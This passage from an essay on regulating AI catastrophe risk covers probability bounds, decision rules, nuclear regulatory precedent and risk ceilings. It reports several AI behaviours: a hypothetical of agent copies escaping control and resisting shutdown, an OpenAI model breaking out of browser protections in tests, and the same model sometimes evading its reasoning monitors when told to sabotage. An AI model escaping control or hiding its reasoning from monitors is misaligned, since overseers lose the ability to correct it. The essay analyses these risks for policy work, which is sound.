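The sharpest criticism comes from AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which first appeared in 2024 and was republished in October 2026. It argues that these probabilities give vague fears a "facade of quantification", because no validated model or method produces them. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Officials who impose costly rules owe the public an explanation beyond an expert's estimate of 10%.

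This objection seems right about an estimate given without an argument. It is weaker against an estimate derived in explicit steps, because an official can explain the steps and an opponent can say which one is wrong. The objection also applies to claims that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, because no validated method shows that either, and being unable to measure a risk is not evidence that it is small.

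The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses shaped by what people want, and she has written that estimates of AI doom are "all over the place because we are clueless". Such wide disagreement is a reason to doubt any single figure. A lower bound requires agreement only on the low end of the range, although Carlsmith's reviewers couldn't agree even on that.

Forecasters usually prove themselves by setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford observes that this doesn't work for the death of all humans. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters also estimate smaller losses that people can observe, starting from a billion pounds or a thousand lives. If an argument for catastrophe also implied a 50% chance each year that AI would cause a billion-pound loss, three years without such a loss would count against the argument, because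 there would be only a 12.5% chance of that if the argument were right.

The project's forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. Harford offers this as a sign that they do not foresee our imminent demise. But the figure doesn't show whether the risk is above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk of less than 0.5% over four years could be as high as about 0.12% a year, which is twelve times that limit.

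Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that the prospect of extinction distorts risk calculations. When the potential loss is large enough, almost any measure to prevent it looks acceptable, even though an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. This is a good objection to multiplying a tiny probability by eight billion lives. A threshold on likelihood avoids the problem because it uses the size of the harm only to determine which limit applies. A critic who argues that the risk exceeds that limit therefore has to support the probability, and can't make up for weak evidence by describing a larger disaster.

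### A premise that nobody has proved

Thorstad objects to the content of Carlsmith's argument, which depends on the idea that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for disaster needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Power would help people achieve most of their goals too, yet few try to take over the world. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), criticises attempts to prove the thesis mathematically.

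If Thorstad is right, a critic has no well-supported lower bound on the probability of one of the steps, so the lower bound for the whole route is zero or close to it. The risk could still exceed the limit, because AI systems might seek power even if nobody has proved that they would. The objection also doesn't affect routes through human misuse, which Carlsmith left out of his 5% estimate.

### Lower probabilities

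A single number cannot express the position of someone who accepts Thorstad's criticism and still thinks a disaster is possible. Some statisticians and philosophers therefore describe a partial belief with two numbers, a lower and an upper probability.

Suppose you know that a bag of 100 balls contains 10 red balls and 60 white ones, and the other 30 could be any colour. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 10%, if none of the 30 is red, and at most 40%, if all of them are. These are the lower and upper probabilities of red. You can also define them using a ticket that pays €1 if the ball is red. The lower probability is the most you would pay for the ticket (10 cents), and the upper probability is the least you would accept for selling one (40 cents). At prices in between, you would neither buy nor sell.

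The two numbers are linked by a simple rule. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it won't happen. In the bag, 60 balls are certainly not red, so the upper probability of red is 1 − 0.6, or 40%. The rule explains why the two kinds of argument need different evidence:

- A risk is above the limit if its *lower* probability is above the limit. Evidence that some route leads to harm raises the lower probability.
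- A risk is below the limit if its *upper* probability is below the limit. Only evidence that harm will not happen, by any route, brings the upper probability down.

If neither is true, the evidence supports neither claim.

*We're all going to die?*, an essay on international relations, argues that figures such as 10% present ignorance as known odds. Someone forced to give one number might say 50% both for heads on a coin they know to be fair and for an event they know nothing about. Giving a lower and an upper probability distinguishes the two cases, because both are 50% for the coin, while for the unknown event they are 0% and 100%.

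Lower probabilities multiply along a chain, as floors do. If the three steps of the hypothetical route have lower probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, each given the steps before it, the lower probability of the harm is at least 0.1%. If Thorstad's argument reduces the lower probability of one of Carlsmith's steps to zero, the lower probability of his route is also zero, but its upper probability does not change. Hinton's remarks could also be read as giving a lower probability somewhat above 1% and a range that includes 10%.

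This language still requires judgement. Someone has to decide which of the unknown balls could be red, and AI has no equivalent of a known number of balls. If a person starts with a range from 0 to 100% and rules out no starting belief, however extreme, no evidence will narrow the range. Every useful lower probability therefore depends on some assumption, and whoever states the probability should also state the assumption.

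### A template for the claim

Sienicki and Sienicki hold that anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe needs to specify the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. A claim about a threshold also needs a severity, a baseline, a lower bound for each step, and a statement of what would make its author withdraw it. The last column fills in the template for the hypothetical company.

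| Part | What to state | Hypothetical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happens, and whose AI causes it | Copies of the company's agents, outside its control, cause deaths |
| Severity | The smallest harm that counts | More than 1,000 deaths in one event |
| Period | Start and end dates | January 1 to December 31, 2027 |
| Baseline | What the author compares the risk with | Only events that would not have happened without the agents, with no credit for harms they prevent |
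| Assumptions | What must stay true | The agents keep their present access and safeguards |
| Floors | A minimum for each step, given the earlier ones | 20%, 10% and 5%, so at least 0.1% |
| Evidence | The support for each floor | Containment tests, shutdown drills and specialists' estimates, in that order |
| Withdrawal | Results that would defeat the claim | A long run of successful drills, or the loss of the agents' internet access |

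The author should decide in advance what evidence would lead them to withdraw the claim. The second floor is that in at least 10% of escapes, nobody shuts the copies down for 30 days. If the company ran 30 realistic drills and shut down the copies in time in every one, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 10%, and the author would have to give up both that floor and the figure of 0.1%. The weaker claim, that the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, would still hold until the failure rate fell below 1%, which would take about 300 successful drills if the other floors stayed the same. Even then, the company would have dealt with only one route to disaster, and it would have to deal with all the others before claiming that the total risk was below the limit.

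## Deciding when the estimate is a range

Suppose a developer may release a model only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1%, and its analysts can say only that the chance lies between 0.001% and 1%. If they spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold band is equally likely, the median is about 0.03%, which is within the limit. But the mean is about 0.14% and the 95th percentile is about 0.7%, and both exceed it. People who agree on the evidence could still disagree about the release if they compare different figures with the limit.

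The mean is well above the median because nearly all of it comes from the top band:

| Band | Chance that the true risk is in it | Average risk within it | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3 | 0.004% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 | 0.04% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 3 | 0.39% | 90% |

A developer that used the median would accept a one-in-three chance of being over the limit, and would ignore how far over it might be.

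### Rules for choosing

A regulator that compares the mean with the limit controls the expected number of catastrophes. If it approves 1,000 activities with a mean risk of 0.1% a year each, it should expect about one catastrophe a year, however wide the ranges are. But the mean depends on the top of the range, where the evidence is usually weakest. If the analysts raised the top from 1% to 10%, the mean would rise to 1.1%.

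A rule based on the 95th percentile requires the developer to be 95% confident that the risk is below the limit. This gives the developer a reason to do research that narrows the range, and it protects people against moderate errors, as the safety margin in the EU Code of Practice is meant to do. But the rule doesn't account for how large the risk could be above the 95th percentile. If there is a 96% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 4% chance that it is 50%, the 95th percentile is 0.01%. The developer may then go ahead, although the mean is 2%, twenty times the limit of 0.1%.

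When experts disagree about how AI systems behave and how much weight to give each theory, a regulator can use the highest risk estimate from any credible theory. In the first example, it would compare 1% with the limit. Someone still has to decide which theories are credible, and a single pessimistic theory can determine every decision. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested uses this kind of rule, and in its cautious settings it rejected almost every action.

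A regulator can also decide who has the burden of proof. With the range above, the developer can't show that the risk is below 0.1%, and a critic can't show that it is higher. If the burden is on the developer, it can't release the model. That seems fair, since the developer has the best access to the evidence and can pay for more. However, some harmless models will stay unreleased because nobody could prove them harmless.

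Procedural details can shift this burden. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may release the model. An unfinished evaluation has the same effect as a favourable one, so in practice the burden is on CAISI.

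### The cost of precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

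The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, for example, and a principle that forbids every unproven risk would forbid both choices. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle against catastrophes, provided regulators also consider what the precautions cost.

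Sunstein's objection has more force against precautions aimed at moderate harms than against those aimed at the largest ones. Suppose that withholding an AI model for a year avoids a 0.14% chance of a disaster but delays a medical use that would save 50 lives. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, withholding the model saves 1.4 lives on average and loses 50. If it would kill a million, withholding the model saves about 1,400 lives on average and still loses 50.

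*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation for now while the government builds the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This keeps the burden of precaution low, but it works only if the need becomes clear before the harm happens. That is less likely for a sudden catastrophe than for a problem that grows gradually.

### When more evidence is worth the wait

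Waiting for more evidence makes sense if the evidence could change the decision and the expected gain from deciding better outweighs the expense of the tests and the losses from delay. Economists call that gain the value of information.

In an invented example, releasing a model would bring $1 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits equal the expected cost when the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, the limit used above. With a mean risk of 0.14%, releasing now would lose about $450 million on average, so without further evidence the developer should withhold the model.

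Now suppose a test can show whether the true risk is above or below 0.1%. There is a two-in-three chance that it is below, and the average risk in that case is about 0.02%. The developer would then release the model and gain about $785 million on average. Two thirds of that is about $520 million, which is the most the developer should be willing to lose through testing and delay. A less accurate test is worth less:

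| How often the test is right | Average risk after a favourable result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.02% | $520 million |
| 80% of the time | 0.06% | $225 million |
| 60% of the time | 0.11% | Nothing |

The test that is right 60% of the time provides some information, but even a favourable result would leave the mean above the limit, so the developer would withhold the model either way. People who object to pricing a catastrophe in dollars can still ask whether any possible result would change the developer's decision. If none would, the developer has no reason to wait for the test.

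### How nuclear regulators treated a doubtful estimate

In the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide what to do with an uncertain estimate. Its Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. When the commission released the study in 1975, it told the press that someone living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident.

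In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the probabilities in the reactor study they reviewed were too high or too low. The study had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which could make its estimates too low, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made them too high. The reviewers were certain only that the study had understated its error bounds, and they could not say by how much. Lewis agreed when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

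Understating the uncertainty can make a risk look smaller even if the central estimate is right. Suppose the median is 1 in 20,000, the uncertainty is lognormal, and the true value is 90% likely to be within a factor of five of the median. The mean is then about 1 in 12,000. If the factor should have been 50, the mean is about 1 in 1,200 and the 95th percentile is 1 in 400. If a limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the mean, a plant could therefore pass under the first range and fail by a wide margin under the second, even though the median is the same.

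The nuclear industry thought the study had overestimated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the mean was most likely 12 times too high and that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement saying that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as "the principal basis for any regulatory decision". Comparisons are more reliable because some errors cancel out. If analysts have put the failure rate of every pump three times too low, the ranking of two designs that use the same pumps may well be right.

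The commission also told its staff to point out how hard it is to have high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience". One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever provide such confidence for core meltdowns. AI developers are in a weaker position, because four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.75 catastrophes a year.

Despite these doubts, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supported wider use of the method. In 1989 its research office published a draft of an updated study of five plants. The commission asked for a peer review of the draft because it expected the results to play a significant part in its policy on severe accidents. The estimates had become one input to decisions, which is roughly the role that Koessler and colleagues recommend for estimates of AI risk.

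### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI recently took precautions with a model because it lacked evidence that the model was safe, before it had shown that the model was dangerous. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches the Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

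Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and monitored everything the model did as an agent for risky actions. It also paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

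Further tests confirmed the suspicion within a month. In one, Astra broke through a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as Critical and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks but attributed that pause to the Hugging Face break-in.

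A "cannot rule out" rule makes sense when a false alarm costs much less than a missed danger. Suppose the extra precautions cost $300 million, and handling a Critical model without them would cost $30 billion on average (both figures are invented). The company should then take the precautions if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the model is Critical. OpenAI did not say how low that chance would have to be for it to consider Critical ruled out. No test can reduce the chance to zero, so the company still has to use its judgement.

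OpenAI applied a looser standard to the safeguards. It wrote that it believed they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", without giving a probability or saying that it could rule out such harm. In the company's tests of attempts to get around Astra's cyber restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests resembled real attacks, Astra would fail to refuse about one request in twelve, so preventing harm would depend heavily on the filters and account monitoring behind it.

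OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. But it also reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. The monitoring layer had therefore become weaker while others had improved, and OpenAI published no estimate of the combined effect. If OpenAI had applied its August rule to the safeguards as well, it would have had to show that the risk was below some stated number.

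### A ceiling on monthly risk

A limit on risk can also control how fast companies develop AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests that the government could limit the existential risk each company creates, for instance to 1% a month. The group calls this limit "enormously high" compared with those in aviation, but thinks companies might find even this extremely difficult to meet while AI is rapidly improving itself.

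Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. In the model, the hazard per month is

(danger of running the current AI + danger of making it more capable) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If the next step in development would take the hazard above the ceiling, the company has to slow down until S has grown enough. Better safety research therefore allows faster development.

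Gan's main example takes its figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The United States can take another 12 months before a rival catches up. The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Without safety knowledge, S, running the final AI would exceed that ceiling by a factor of about 57, so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. Even if the companies spent all their computing power on safety research, S would grow by at most 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 would take at least 17.2 months.

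That fits within the 30 months available if safety research is as productive as the example assumes, but nobody knows how productive it is. Gan uses a worst-case rule, under which the regulator's promise must hold for every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out, compared with the assumed level | Can it promise both? | Loss of services to customers over five years |
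|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

To keep both promises, the companies first spend up to a year on safety research alone. They then follow their original development path, which takes a smaller share of their computing power because the total supply has grown. The last two rows give a value of information, showing that evidence that safety research is at least as productive as assumed would save customers about 9% of five years' services.

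The ceiling limits the hazard in any one month but only loosely limits the total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77%. The simulated totals are far lower because the hazard is below the ceiling most of the time. The total for the plan in the 69% row is 8% if productivity is that low. A regulator could instead limit the cumulative risk directly. To guarantee a total below 10% with a monthly ceiling alone, the regulator would have to set the ceiling at about one-fourteenth of its current level.

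The model also contains a version of Sunstein's objection. A regulator could slow development by capping the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, whatever the level of risk. If safety research then produced nothing useful, the cap would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the example, because people would be exposed to dangerous AI for longer at each stage. Gan treats these figures as judgements rather than estimates. The model also assumes that companies obey and that someone can measure the hazard, which may be the hardest part.

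### Who produces the estimate

Whichever rule a regulator chooses, a company that wants to release a model has a reason to report a low range. It could take the range from the start of this section, extend the bottom from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, and keep the even spread. This would lower the mean from 0.14% to 0.09%, just within the limit, while looking like an honest admission of greater uncertainty. The 95th percentile would still exceed the limit, at about 0.6%.

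A company could also shop around for an assessor who gives a low estimate. If five assessors independently gave single figures spread over the original range, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one figure was below 0.1%. The regulator should therefore choose the assessors, or at least require the company to publish every estimate it commissions.

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as company employees and take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. As with any average, one extreme estimate could decide the result. The group expects companies to put pressure on assessors. It also warns that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that a judgement was biased. Limits on computing power are cruder, but auditors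 can check them more easily.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as run the tests, as such bodies do for food and medicines. They do not count industry associations as independent if AI developers provide nearly all their funding. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that democratic governments, rather than companies alone, must ultimately determine the rules. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues says it remains unsettled who should build and check the risk models, and calls for independent evaluation and tiered disclosure.

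Outside reviewers also need to be able to follow the calculation. Lewis and colleagues called the Reactor Safety Study "inscrutable" and found it very difficult to trace any calculation through the report. In some cases the study's staff had ignored or evaded sound criticism. An AI developer could make review easier by publishing the full range, the weight it gave each part and the reasons for those weights. A regulator who preferred a different decision rule could then apply it to the same evidence.
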